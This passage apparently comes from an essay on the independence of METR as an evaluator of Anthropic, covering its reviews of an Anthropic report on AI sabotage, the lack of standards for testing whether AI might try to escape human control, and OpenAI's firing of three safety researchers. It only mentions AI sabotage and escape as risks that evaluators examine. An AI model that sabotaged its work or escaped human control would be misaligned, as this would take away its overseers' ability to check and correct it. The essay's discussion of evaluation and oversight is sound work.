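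The companies give METR substantial free use of their models. They also control whether it gets access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices on its equipment. It's hard to see how an evaluator could do this kind of work without some operational dependence.

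Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR also lacks the legal powers of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, to whom Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

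The criticism of METR's powers is sound, but the suggestion that friendship makes METR lenient fits its record less well. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, and published both reviews with a list of the differences between them. In May, METR (2026) wrote of another Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One objection was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed to show much. Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the harsh reviews did not end the relationship. Another company might react differently, and an evaluator that expects to lose access may soften a finding without anyone noticing.

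METR also has interests that favour the opposite conclusion. It exists because its staff and donors think humanity could lose control of AI, and a finding that AI research is accelerating supports that view and the case for more evaluators. Readers who discount Anthropic's "not yet" because it suits the company should make some allowance for METR's interests too. METR's conclusion that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe deserves more confidence, because an organisation worried about catastrophe had less to gain from it.

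A better-funded auditor with legal powers would still lack agreed standards to audit against. Cotra (2026) makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity while working at METR. Accountants can verify a company's accounts because settled rules specify what the accounts must contain. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks such methods will not develop if the public sees only the auditor's verdict and not the evidence.

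### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

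The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff may send to outsiders, even to an approved evaluator, but it can also use those rules to punish people for honesty it finds inconvenient. Either way, an employee who has read about the case may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Written terms that state what staff may share and protect them when they share it would reduce that hesitation, without requiring anyone to trust OpenAI's account or the researchers'.
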